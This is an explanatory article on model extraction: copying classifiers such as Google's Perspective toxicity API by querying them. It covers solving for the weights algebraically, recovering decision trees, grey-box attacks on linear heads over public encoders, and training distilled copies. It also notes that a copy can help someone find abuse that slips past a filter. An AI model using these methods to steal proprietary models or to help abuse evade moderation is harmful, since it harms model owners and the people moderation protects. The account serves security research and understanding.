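# Copying a Narrow Classifier Through Its API

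## What it means to copy a classifier through its API

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or reader comments into toxic or not toxic. Many classifiers run on their owners' computers and answer outsiders through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends a request and another returns a reply. Outsiders don't receive the classifier itself, but someone who collects enough of its answers can build a second model that gives nearly the same answers. The classifier behind the API is called the target, and the second model is called the copy. A query is one input that the copier sends to the target, together with the answer that comes back. The query budget is the number of queries that the copier can make or that the owner allows.

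### From a text to a verdict

A modern text classifier typically has two parts. The encoder, by far the larger, is a neural network that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers. The linear head multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If h(x) is the encoder's list for the text x, w the list of weights and b a constant, the score is

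s(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

To turn a score such as 0.87 into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.7, and treat every text that reaches it as toxic. The resulting decision, toxic or not toxic, is called the label, and the inputs at which the label changes make up the decision boundary. Copiers much prefer scores to labels because scores carry more information. Two comments that score 0.71 and 0.99 get the same label, so a copier who receives only labels cannot tell which one is borderline and which is flagrant.

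An owner who offers such an API shows users only the classifier's answers. The weights, the training data and usually the network's design stay hidden.

### Perspective API

Perspective, a toxicity rater launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a unit of Google, is probably the best-known narrow classifier with a public API. It is free to use, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* schedules the service to end after 31 December 2026. In the format specified by Google's *Perspective Comment Analyzer API*, a request contains a comment's text, its language, the attributes to score and an optional flag that tells Google not to store the text. The reply contains a summary score for each attribute and, where the model supports it, separate scores for parts of the comment, but no model weights or training examples. In Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a sample comment receives a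 toxicity score of 0.9.

The main attribute is toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines it as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of the kind that makes people leave a discussion. It lists six more attributes: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. The scores are independent and need not add up to 1, since a comment can be both an insult and a threat.

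Researchers disagree about what a score of 0.9 means. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) treats it as a level of confidence because Jigsaw calibrated the scores statistically. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real forum. They argue that the score therefore measures neither how severe a comment is nor how common such comments are. A copier can ignore this dispute because the copy has to return the same number either way.

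Jigsaw trained its models on human ratings and, in part, on the outputs of other models. *Lost in Distillation* (Chvasta, Lees and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the Jigsaw team, describes the second method. The team trained BERT, a large language model, on 6.8 million examples, most of them comments that people had rated for toxicity, and used it to score another 28 million comments. They then trained a convolutional network, an older kind of model that takes much less computation to run, on those scores and the original human ratings. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and the inputs and outputs the second model learns from are called the transfer set. The small network did as well as the large one on ordinary comments but worse on harder tests.

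*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later design, a single network trained for many languages on 38 million records. The texts came from API callers who had not set the flag against storage, and human annotators labelled them. In December 2021 Jigsaw deployed this network for ten new languages and kept the older models for the existing ones, so callers in different languages were querying different classifiers through one API.

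Jigsaw was open about all this by the standards of commercial services, and published papers, datasets and some documentation of its models. But Hartmann and colleagues found that it did not document who the annotators were or that the system scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and that it retrained the model without version numbers or a changelog. An outsider could have a good idea of what type of network was behind the API without having any of its weights.

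The Perspective API was widely used. Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day in February 2021. A later Jigsaw page, *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, gives a figure of almost two billion a day, from more than 1,000 partners, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Hartmann and colleagues collected 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training text for such models.

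### Fidelity and accuracy

A copy can be good in two different senses, and Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, made the distinction standard. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which copy and target give the same verdict, right or wrong. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model agrees with the true answer, which for toxicity can only mean the answer that human raters give. Write f(x) for the target's label, g(x) for the copy's and y for the raters'. Then

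fidelity of the copy = Pr[g(x) = f(x)]

accuracy of the copy = Pr[g(x) = y].

The two differ wherever the target errs, and Perspective's errors follow known patterns. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces such false alarms to the training set, in which most comments that named a race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report from the literature that the system also flags people who are responding to abuse and misses hostile comments that contain no hostile words. The table below shows all three mistakes in a set of ten comments. All the comments except the third are invented, as are all of the copy's verdicts.

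| | Comment | Raters | Target | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thanks, that clears it up. | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
| 2 | You are an idiot. | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| 3 | I am a gay man. | not toxic | toxic | toxic |
| 4 | The bridge closes at nine. | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
| 5 | Shut up, you worthless troll. | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| 6 | Calling her an idiot is not an argument. | not toxic | toxic | toxic |
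| 7 | We all know what their sort gets up to. | toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
| 8 | I disagree with the second paragraph. | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
| 9 | Damn, what a goal! | not toxic | not toxic | toxic |
| 10 | I will find you and hurt you. | toxic | toxic | toxic |

The target agrees with the raters on seven of the ten comments. The copy agrees with the target on nine, so its fidelity is 90 per cent. Its accuracy is only 60 per cent, because it repeats all three of the target's mistakes and adds one of its own at the ninth comment. A model trained from scratch that got all ten right would have an accuracy of 100 per cent, but it would fail as a copy because its fidelity would be only 70 per cent.

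When there are only two labels, exactly one of the copy and the target is right whenever they disagree. The copy's accuracy can therefore differ from the target's by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. If the target is right 70 per cent of the time, a copy with 90 per cent fidelity is right between 60 and 80 per cent of the time.

Either figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured on. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured agreement both on test data that resembled the training data and on points sampled uniformly from the input space. The second measure has little practical use for text, because nearly every possible string of characters is gibberish that no one will post. Agreement on every input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence, cannot always be achieved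 with a practical number of queries. They prove that some shallow networks give a non-zero output on such a small part of the input space that a copier needs exponentially many queries to find it. A claim that someone has copied a toxicity classifier therefore nearly always means that the copy agrees with the original on ordinary comments.

### Why a narrow judgement is easier to copy

In its guide *Model Extraction*, RAND, an American research organisation, rates the difficulty of copying a model as low to moderate and says it rises with the complexity of the model's outputs. A toxicity rating is about as simple as an output can be. The copier can compare the copy's rating with the target's by subtracting one from the other. Two paragraphs from a general language model are harder to compare, because they may differ in every word and still be equally good answers.

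Someone copying a narrow classifier also has only one task to cover. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Google's analysts inferred that the senders wanted its reasoning ability in languages other than English. That is a fraction of what Gemini does, but the prompts still had to cover a wide variety of tasks. Someone copying a toxicity rater needs comments, which are easy to find. The Civil Comments collection, which Jigsaw's researchers used, holds 1.8 million in the public domain, and Perspective API's developer pages point to a corpus of conversations from Wikipedia's talk pages. Jagielski and colleagues think it natural to assume that a copier has such material, since a person who wants a classifier for private use presumably has texts to classify.

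Rating comments for toxicity still requires a fair command of slang and insinuation. But the copier does not have to teach the copy English through the API, because pre-trained encoders are free to download. The copier only needs the queries to teach the copy how the target rates what the encoder can already represent.

### Motives and names

Some copiers want to avoid a fee or a rate limit. Perspective is free, but *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the free tier's limit as one query a second, and at that rate ten million comments take almost four months. A competitor may want a rival product without paying for millions of human ratings. An auditor may want a fixed copy to study after the owner has changed or withdrawn the original. Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts for a similar purpose. And a person who wants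 to get abuse past the filter can test a private copy to find what it misses, where the owner can't see the queries.

These aims require different kinds of copies. The competitor wants accuracy and would prefer a copy without the target's mistakes. The auditor and the evader want fidelity because they are looking for those mistakes.

Model owners call unauthorised copying theft. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes it as "a method of intellectual property theft", but adds that distillation has legitimate uses and that Google Cloud sells tools for it. Google objects to distilling Gemini without permission, which breaks its terms of service. Researchers more often speak of "model extraction", though their terms vary. Tramèr and colleagues put "steal" in quotation marks in their abstract but not in their title. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) prefer "stealing" in *I Know What You Trained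 Last Summer*, a survey of more than 100 papers, and list many names for the copy, including substitute, surrogate, knockoff, clone and student.

The last of these is also the usual word in distillation, and it fits because the method is the same. Chvasta and colleagues at Jigsaw scored millions of comments with one model and trained another on the scores, as an outsider would do through the API. But they had two advantages that an outsider lacks. Their small network also learned from the original human ratings, and it started with the large model's numerical representations of words.

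### Origins

The idea goes back to Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), which considers a spammer who can send test messages through a filter and see which ones it blocks. The spammer takes a blocked message and changes it, one feature at a time, into one that got through. The feature whose change flips the verdict must carry weight in the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek proved that, where features can take any numerical value, further queries can recover all the weights of a linear filter to any desired precision, and that the number of queries grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Choosing each query based on earlier answers resembles active learning, but Lowd and Meek distinguished the two because their spammer didn't need the whole decision boundary, only the disguise that would get an advertisement through with the least change. Most of the literature dates from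 2016 or later, when researchers turned to commercial services. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained substitutes on the labels returned by classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, in order to find inputs that would fool the originals. Tramèr and colleagues aimed to copy the model itself, working on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML and using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's.

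## Computing the classifier exactly from its scores

If the target is simple enough, a copier can solve for its weights instead of training a model. Each score gives an equation in the unknown weights, and a few dozen or a few hundred scores are enough to solve for all of them. The standard case is logistic regression, which applies a linear head to numbers that describe the input, with no encoder.

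### One equation per score

Suppose that d numbers describe each input, that x is the list of them, and that the target returns the score p = σ(w · x + b). The function σ never gives two numbers the same result, so the copier can undo it. Write z for w · x + b. Then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and 1 − p = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z)). Dividing the first by the second gives p / (1 − p) = e^z, and taking logarithms gives

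log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b.

The left-hand side is called the log-odds, and the copier can calculate it from the score. The copier also knows x, having chosen it, so each score gives a linear equation whose unknowns are the d weights and the constant b. Tramèr and colleagues point out that d + 1 scores are necessary and sufficient to find these unknowns, as long as none of the equations follows from the others. The copier can choose all the inputs in advance and send them in one batch.

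Take a target with two features, w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. Three queries are enough:

| Input | Score | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The first line gives b, and subtracting it from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. A fourth query can check the result. The recovered model predicts a score of 0.818 for the input (1, 1), and a clearly different score from the API would mean the target is not a logistic regression on these two features.

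The scores in the table have only three decimals, so a copier who used them would get b = 0.498 and w = (2.000, −0.996). Such errors grow as scores approach 0 or 1. Moving from 0.500 to 0.501 changes the log-odds by 0.004, while moving from 0.990 to 0.991 changes them by more than 0.1. The errors also depend on the choice of inputs. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026), a paper on tracing where images come from, proves that the error in the recovered weights is at most the error in the log-odds times a factor that is large when some inputs nearly duplicate combinations of others. Copiers therefore collect more scores than they need and look for the weights that best fit all of them.

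### Models on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues first tried the method on logistic regressions they had trained on public data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy classified every input they tested the same way as its target. The number of queries depends on the number of features and not on the amount of training data, so a model trained on a million labelled examples takes no more queries to copy than one with the same number of features trained on a hundred.

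Amazon's prediction service was a little harder because it transformed the inputs before the model received them. It split each numerical feature into ranges and gave each range its own weight, without telling users where the edges were. The researchers found the edges by varying one feature at a time and noting where the score jumped. The service also accepted incomplete inputs and treated missing features as zero, so the researchers could send a query with only one feature filled in and get an equation with only one unknown weight. Where the documentation didn't explain how the service worked, they guessed, extracted a model on that assumption and checked whether it matched.

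The table shows four of their attacks on the two services. All four copies agreed with their targets on 100 per cent of the tested inputs.

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | logistic regression | handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | logistic regression | census records (income) | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
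| BigML | decision tree | a survey on how people like their steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

At Amazon's price of $0.0001 a prediction, the two logistic regressions cost 7 and 15 cents.

None of these models read text. The researchers thought that simple text features, such as counts of each word, would also be easy to work out, but they did not test this. The arithmetic is easy for a comment filter that adds up one weight per word. An empty comment reveals b, and a one-word comment then reveals that word's weight, so a filter with a vocabulary of 50,000 words would take 50,001 queries.

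If the model has a hidden layer, a set of intermediate units between the features and the score, the equations are no longer linear and are much harder to solve. The solver may return weights that fit most of the answers but not all. For a small network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknowns, Tramèr and colleagues got 98.7 per cent agreement on test data with 2,225 queries and 99.96 per cent with 11,125. They found the weights by gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, so their method was closer to training a copy than to solving for the weights exactly.

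### Finding the paths through a decision tree

Logarithms don't help with decision trees. A tree runs an input through a series of tests, such as whether a loan applicant's savings exceed a certain sum, and each route through the tests ends at a leaf that holds a label and a confidence score. The score stays the same until the input crosses a threshold and lands in a different leaf.

Tramèr and colleagues used the combination of label and score to tell the leaves apart. In their example, a tree tests an object's size, from 0 to 100, and its colour. The copier sends a red object of size 50 and notes the answer. Changing the size to 0 or 100 changes the answer, so the tree must test size. The copier repeatedly halves the interval and finds that the answer changes at 40 and at 60. It then holds the size at 50 and tries the other colours. This establishes that the first leaf takes red objects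 with sizes above 40 and up to 60. The copier repeats the process from each query that landed in a new leaf, and stops when it finds no more new leaves.

Incomplete inputs made this much faster on BigML. When a query lacked the feature tested at a node, BigML returned the answer stored at that node. An empty query therefore returned the root's answer. The copier could then fill in one feature at a time, and only the feature tested at the root changed the answer. By repeating this down the tree, the researchers extracted a tree with 318 leaves in 29,609 queries instead of 101,057.

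The first method can miss branches when several leaves give the same answer. The steak tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score, so this method missed many branches and reached 92 per cent agreement on test data. The top-down version still reached 100 per cent.

### A public encoder with a private head

This method may still work on a modern text classifier whose encoder has a hundred million weights or more, because the owner often hasn't trained the encoder. Gaikwad (2026) observes in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* that classifiers increasingly run as small heads on top of frozen language-model encoders, which the owner uses exactly as someone else published them. MiniLM-L6, one of the encoders in Gaikwad's experiments, turns a text into 384 numbers.

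A copier who knows which encoder the target uses can download it and compute the list h(x) for any text. The equation is then the same as before, with h(x) in place of x:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w · h(x) + b.

The classifier has 384 weights and one constant, so 385 unrounded scores are enough in principle to compute it exactly. Collecting them would take about 15 seconds at 25 queries a second, or less than seven minutes at one query a second, the limit on Perspective's free tier.

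*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) develops and tests this attack. The paper calls it grey-box because the copier can see part of the target. It assumes that the encoder is public, the private part is a single linear layer, and the API returns a probability for each class. The copier does not know the training data.

Earlier algebraic attacks relied on choosing the exact numbers that went into a layer. A copier who can only send text can't do this, because nobody knows how to write a sentence that an encoder will turn into a list with a 1 in the seventh place and zeros elsewhere. The researchers showed that the copier only has to know the numbers. Any collection of texts will work if their lists are varied enough to make the equations independent, and the lists from a random collection almost certainly are. For classifiers with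 more than two classes, the researchers subtracted the logarithm of one class's probability from the logarithms of the others, which again gives linear equations. Because computers work with limited precision, the researchers collected more answers than there were unknowns and took the least-squares solution, which has the smallest total squared error. The core of the attack took 20 lines of code.

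They tested the method on a classifier that judged whether sentences were positive or negative. It was built on a frozen copy of BERT, which represented each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. With 769 queries, the copy agreed with the target on every sentence in the validation set. A harder task, deciding which of three relations held between two sentences, took about twice as many queries as the encoder had outputs, and agreement was again 100 per cent.

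However, these targets were poor classifiers that an owner who cared about accuracy would not have deployed. With the encoder frozen, the sentiment model was right 75 per cent of the time. Retraining the encoder along with the head raised this to 91 per cent. On the harder task, it raised accuracy from 43 to 83 per cent.

Better encoders have since made freezing more attractive. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation classifier that the Singapore government uses, built on frozen embeddings from OpenAI. An embedding is the list of numbers an encoder produces, here 3,072 of them. In a pilot test, the design did about as well as a retrained model with eight billion weights, and training it took a minute on an ordinary processor instead of 16 hours on a specialised one. OpenAI keeps the encoder private but sells the embeddings to anyone, and the grey-box attack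 needs only the embeddings.

Even so, the simple equations would not recover LionGuard 2. A single linear layer on 3,072 numbers has 3,073 unknowns, but LionGuard 2's head has about 850,000 because it contains another layer. An attack is unnecessary anyway because the developers have published the weights.

### When the owner has retrained the encoder

If the owner has retrained the encoder, the copier's public version gives slightly wrong lists, which make every equation slightly wrong too. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that the algebraic copy stayed close to the target after light retraining, but agreement fell as the retraining became more aggressive. At the strongest setting, they report up to 82 per cent agreement on the sentiment task. Two classifiers guessing at random between positive and negative would agree half the time, so this is a mediocre copy, though it took only about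 1,800 queries. An earlier attack based on training used 67,349 queries and agreed with its target about ten percentage points more often. On the task with three classes, the algebraic copy agreed with its target only 44 per cent of the time.

Copies made by querying the larger sentiment model with ordinary sentences agreed with it on 81 per cent of ordinary sentences, compared with 63 per cent for copies made by querying it with strings of nonsense.

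The researchers then combined algebra with training in a hybrid attack. The copier first trains the public encoder and a new head to reproduce the target's answers, which brings the encoder closer to the owner's retrained version. The copier then discards the new head, computes new lists with the trained encoder and solves for a replacement head by least squares. This second step reuses the answers from the first, so it needs no more queries.

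Training accounted for most of the hybrid copy's fidelity. With 6,734 queries on the sentiment task, the best hybrid copy agreed with its target 95.4 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for training alone. At the larger query budgets, the hybrid matched or beat training alone on agreement in 15 of 18 combinations of model and task, by at most four percentage points. At the smaller budgets, training alone usually did better, probably because the trained encoder was still too far from the target's for the equations to help. The algebraic step is therefore a complete attack only if the owner has not retrained the encoder, though it can otherwise refine a trained copy with little extra effort.

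### Unknown encoders and adjusted scores

A copier who doesn't know the encoder can try the popular public ones, since there are only so many and the same set of answers can test them all. The test needs some spare scores, because 385 equations in 385 unknowns will nearly always have a solution, even with the wrong encoder. If the copier solves with 385 scores and holds back another hundred, only the right encoder will predict the held-back scores almost perfectly. The copier also has to prepare the text as the target does. A copier of Perspective who ignored its 501-character limit would get the wrong list for every longer comment.

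Many owners also calibrate their scores before returning them, so that about 80 per cent of the texts that score 0.8 are in fact toxic. Some methods of calibration make no difference to the attack. A common one multiplies the log-odds by a constant a and adds another constant c. The published log-odds are then

a(w · h(x) + b) + c = (aw) · h(x) + (ab + c),

which is still linear. The copier recovers aw instead of w, and the copy returns exactly the scores that the owner publishes. Other methods pass the scores through an irregular curve or a lookup table. The equations are then no longer linear, and if the table assigns a whole range of raw scores to a single published value, the differences within that range are lost. Rounding the scores has a similar effect, and returning only labels removes the equations altogether.

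Perspective does not meet the main condition for an exact attack because Jigsaw's encoder is not public. An attacker would have to recover both the encoder and the head to copy such a target exactly.

### Recovering a whole network

Cryptographers have worked on that problem since about 2020, mostly for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If the copier moves the input along a straight line, the network's output also follows a straight line until a unit switches on or off and the slope changes. By measuring the slopes on both sides of that change, in many directions, the copier can find the sizes of that unit's weights, and a further step finds their signs. Once the copier has recovered every unit in the first layer, it can start the same procedure on the second.

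Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating the Deep* that earlier methods could not in practice recover weights beyond the third hidden layer. The equations for deeper layers often contained too little information, and bends caused by later layers were easy to mistake for bends caused by the layer under attack. After correcting for both problems, they recovered nearly all the weights that affected the output in two image classifiers with eight hidden layers. On about three quarters of the input space, the copies' outputs differed from the originals' by less than 0.04 per cent.

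Each of those layers had only eight units, and the attacks took hundreds of millions of queries. At 25 queries a second, 300 million queries would take more than four months. When the researchers doubled the layers to 16 units, the full attack stalled at the seventh layer. They also assumed that the copier knew the network's design, could send any list of numbers as input, and received the raw output computed to 64-bit precision, or about 16 significant digits.

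Papers from 2026 relax some of these conditions. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, extended the approach to the smoother units that language models use, and showed that a copier can identify which kind of unit a network uses. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) handles targets that return only labels, but the copier must still know the network's design and be able to choose any numerical inputs. The precision of the target's arithmetic also remains an obstacle. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a paper on recovering weights by measuring a chip's power consumption, rules out the query-based attacks for its targets, which are larger image networks that compute with 16-bit numbers.

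Most current text encoders are transformers, which pass information between words by an operation called attention. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* that a copier can recover a single attention unit, or head, exactly. Their method is close to the one for logistic regression. Attention weighs the items in a sequence against one another, and with only two items the weighting reduces to the function σ, which the copier can undo to get linear equations. For a head that works on lists of d numbers, this takes d² + d queries, or about 590,000 at BERT's width of 768.

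Real transformers add up the results of several heads, so different sets of weights can produce identical outputs, and no number of queries can tell those sets apart. But a copier only needs an equivalent set, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows how to recover one. With twelve heads and a width of 768, the paper's formula gives about 28 million queries for one layer, and BERT has twelve layers. The exact result also requires perfectly precise answers.

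Both proofs let the copier send any sequence of numerical lists, but a text API accepts only words or fragments of words, and the encoder has one fixed list for each fragment in its vocabulary. The copier cannot send an input halfway between "idiot" and "troll", so it cannot move the input along a line and look for bends, or choose the pairs of lists that would isolate an attention head. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) avoids this difficulty by assuming direct access to a block inside the network, which an ordinary API does not offer. Its method recovered the directions of the first-layer weights in one block of a small image transformer to a good approximation, using 8,193 queries to that block.

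Researchers have exactly recovered the final linear layer of commercial language models through their ordinary APIs, and *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains why this works for that layer and not for the rest. A language model computes a score for every possible next token from a much shorter internal list of numbers. After enough queries, each new set of scores is a linear combination of earlier ones. This reveals the length of the internal list and then the layer itself, up to a change of coordinates. A toxicity rater returns far fewer scores than it has internal numbers (one score, or perhaps seven, from a list of several hundred numbers), so the same method does not work.

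None of these attacks recovers a complete transformer-based text classifier from an ordinary API's scores. The exact methods can recover a linear head if the copier can compute the output of the encoder beneath it. To copy a target like Perspective, the copier has to train a model on the scores instead.

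## Training a copy on the classifier's answers

The copier takes a different model and adjusts its weights until its scores come close to the target's. This requires no knowledge of the target's design, so it can work where the algebra fails. The result is an approximation that does not contain the target's weights, and the copier has to measure how good it is.

### The procedure

The copier first gathers texts similar to those on which the copy will have to agree with the target. For a toxicity rater, these are comments. After removing duplicates, the copier sends each text to the API and stores it with the returned score. These pairs make up the transfer set. Storing the date is also useful, because Jigsaw has retrained Perspective without issuing version numbers, and scores from before and after such a change come from different targets.

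The copier then downloads a pre-trained encoder, such as BERT or the newer DeBERTa, and attaches a linear head with random weights. At first the model represents English well, but its scores are meaningless. The copier runs a small batch of texts through it, compares its scores with the stored ones, and changes every weight in the encoder and the head slightly, in the direction that reduces the difference. The copier repeats this for each batch in the transfer set, usually going through the whole set several times. Someone who wants all seven of Perspective's attributes can attach seven heads to one encoder and train them together.

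The copier keeps some of the scored texts, perhaps one in five, out of training. It uses half of these to decide when to stop training, because a model that sees the same texts too often starts to memorise their scores and gets worse on new ones. It uses the other half to test how closely the finished copy matches the classifier.

The result holds only for texts of the same sort. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied image classifiers under many conditions, sometimes using computer-generated pictures as queries. One such copy agreed with its target on 97.5 per cent of held-out generated pictures but on only 74 per cent of real photographs.

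### The loss for one comment

To adjust the weights, the copier needs a number, called the loss, that measures how far the copy's score is from the target's. Write p for the target's score and q for the copy's. A common choice is the cross-entropy,

L(p, q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

where log is the natural logarithm. If the target scores a comment 0.8 and the copy scores it 0.6, then

L = −0.8 log 0.6 − 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.409 + 0.183 = 0.592.

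A copy that also answered 0.8 would still have a loss of −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.500, which is the lowest possible value for this comment. Subtracting that minimum gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q)) = 0.592 − 0.500 = 0.092,

which is zero when the two scores match. The minimum depends only on the target's score, and nothing the copier does to the copy can change it. Training on cross-entropy and training on KL divergence therefore push the weights in exactly the same way.

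The table gives both losses for three possible answers from the copy. The last column shows the cross-entropy for a copier who received only the label "toxic", which amounts to setting p to 1.

| Copy's score | Cross-entropy, target score 0.8 | KL divergence | Cross-entropy, label "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.592 | 0.092 | 0.511 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.140 | 0.051 |

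When the copy is trained on the score, the loss is lowest at 0.8 and rises if the copy's score goes higher. If it is trained on the label instead, the loss keeps falling as the copy's score approaches 1, so training pushes the copy's score above the target's.

The size of each adjustment has a simple form. If the copy's log-odds rise by a small amount, the cross-entropy changes by q − p times that amount. In the example q − p is −0.2, so the copier should raise the log-odds. Each weight wᵢ in the copy's head changes by

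η (p − q) hᵢ(x),

where hᵢ(x) is the number that the weight multiplies and η, the learning rate, is a small constant that the copier chooses. The same difference p − q, passed back through the network, determines the changes in the encoder. Once the copy's score for this comment reaches 0.8, the difference is zero and the comment has no further effect.

### Why a score teaches more than a label

If the copier deletes one insult from a long comment and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the label stays the same, but the drop shows how much the insult contributed to the score.

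Labels can also exaggerate small differences. If the threshold is 0.5, comments that score 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite labels, and training on those labels pushes the copy to separate two comments that the target rates almost the same. Training on labels also ties the copy to the threshold that produced them, whereas a copy trained on scores works with any threshold. This matters for Perspective because its users choose their own thresholds.

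Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers. All six papers that compared scores with labels got better copies from scores. The review also includes results for targets trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each row below compares two versions of the same attack with the same number of queries.

| Pictures sent | Queries | Measure | With labels | With scores |
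|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated photographs | 10,000 | fidelity | 64.2% | 77.3% |
| unrelated photographs | 10,000 | fidelity | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| unrelated photographs | 100,000 | accuracy | 53.6% | 88.2% |
| artificial | 8 million | accuracy | 84.5% | 91.2% |
| artificial | 20 million | accuracy | 78.7% | 91.3% |

The gain from using scores instead of labels ranges from 2 to 35 percentage points, but it is probably smaller for a toxicity rater. A ten-class classifier returns ten probabilities that add up to 1, so each answer contains nine independent numbers, while a toxicity score is only one. All five attacks also used pictures unlike the ones the target was built for, and good queries seem to make up for much of the information that labels leave out. With photographs from the target's own training set, Oliynyk and colleagues reached 89 per cent fidelity from 5,000 labels. Jagielski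 and colleagues had reached 94 per cent from 4,000 sets of scores, though their target was somewhat more accurate, which tends to make copying easier.

### Learning from a model instead of from people

The copier has another advantage over the owner, who had to train the target on ratings from people who disagree about toxicity. Suppose that 80 per cent of all possible raters would call a certain comment toxic, and that a model already scores it 0.8. A single rating will still change the model, because the rating is either 1 or 0. Four times out of five the rating is 0.2 above the score and pushes it up, and one time in five it is 0.8 below the score and pushes it down. These pushes average out only over many ratings. To estimate the 80 per cent with a standard error of five percentage points, the owner would need 64 ratings of that comment, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 64) = 0.05.

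If the target scores the comment 0.8, a copier gets that number from a single query, give or take rounding. A second query returns the same number unless the owner has changed the model. In practice, owners rely on the model to average over similar comments instead of collecting 64 ratings for each one, and the copier receives the result.

The disagreement is considerable. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared Perspective's ratings with their own. Three of them rated 100 documents from the web and agreed with Perspective 88 per cent of the time. On 100 texts written by the language model GPT-2, agreement was 80 per cent. They note that annotators also often disagree with one another, partly because of who they are and partly because of how researchers set the task. Perspective API's research page lists a study that found statistically significant differences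 between groups of raters on comments about identity. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* describes the ratings behind Perspective as moderation verdicts from Wikipedia and samples from other online communities, which may not share Wikipedia's standards. Because the copier only has to reproduce the outcome, it can skip the owner's work of deciding whose ratings to use and how to combine them.

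Consistent answers improve a copy's fidelity to the classifier more than its accuracy. Perspective consistently flagged "I am a gay man" as toxic, and a copy can learn that error as readily as a correct answer. A consistent classifier can still be complicated. If it treats a rare slur in an unusual way, the copier will find out only by sending texts that contain the slur.

### A DeBERTa copy of Perspective

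The best-documented copy of Perspective was a by-product of other research. In *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to make GPT-2 write less abuse. To compare their method with others, they generated 25 continuations for each of 9,907 opening phrases (prompts), and needed a toxicity score for every continuation. That is about 248,000 texts per method, or about 2.2 million across the nine rows of their main comparison. Scoring them all through the API would have taken about a day at 25 queries a second, which they give as its usual speed, and almost four weeks at one query a second. They trained a copy of Perspective instead and used it to score the texts.

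They already had a transfer set, because the prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset that Gehman and colleagues had released in 2020. Gehman and colleagues split web pages that Reddit users had linked to into sentences, scored the sentences with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the 0–1 score range. Without this last step the dataset would have contained little toxic text, since only about 2 per cent of the documents in the collection scored 0.5 or more. They then cut each sentence in half, into a prompt and a continuation, and scored the halves separately. The prompts average about 12 words or word fragments.

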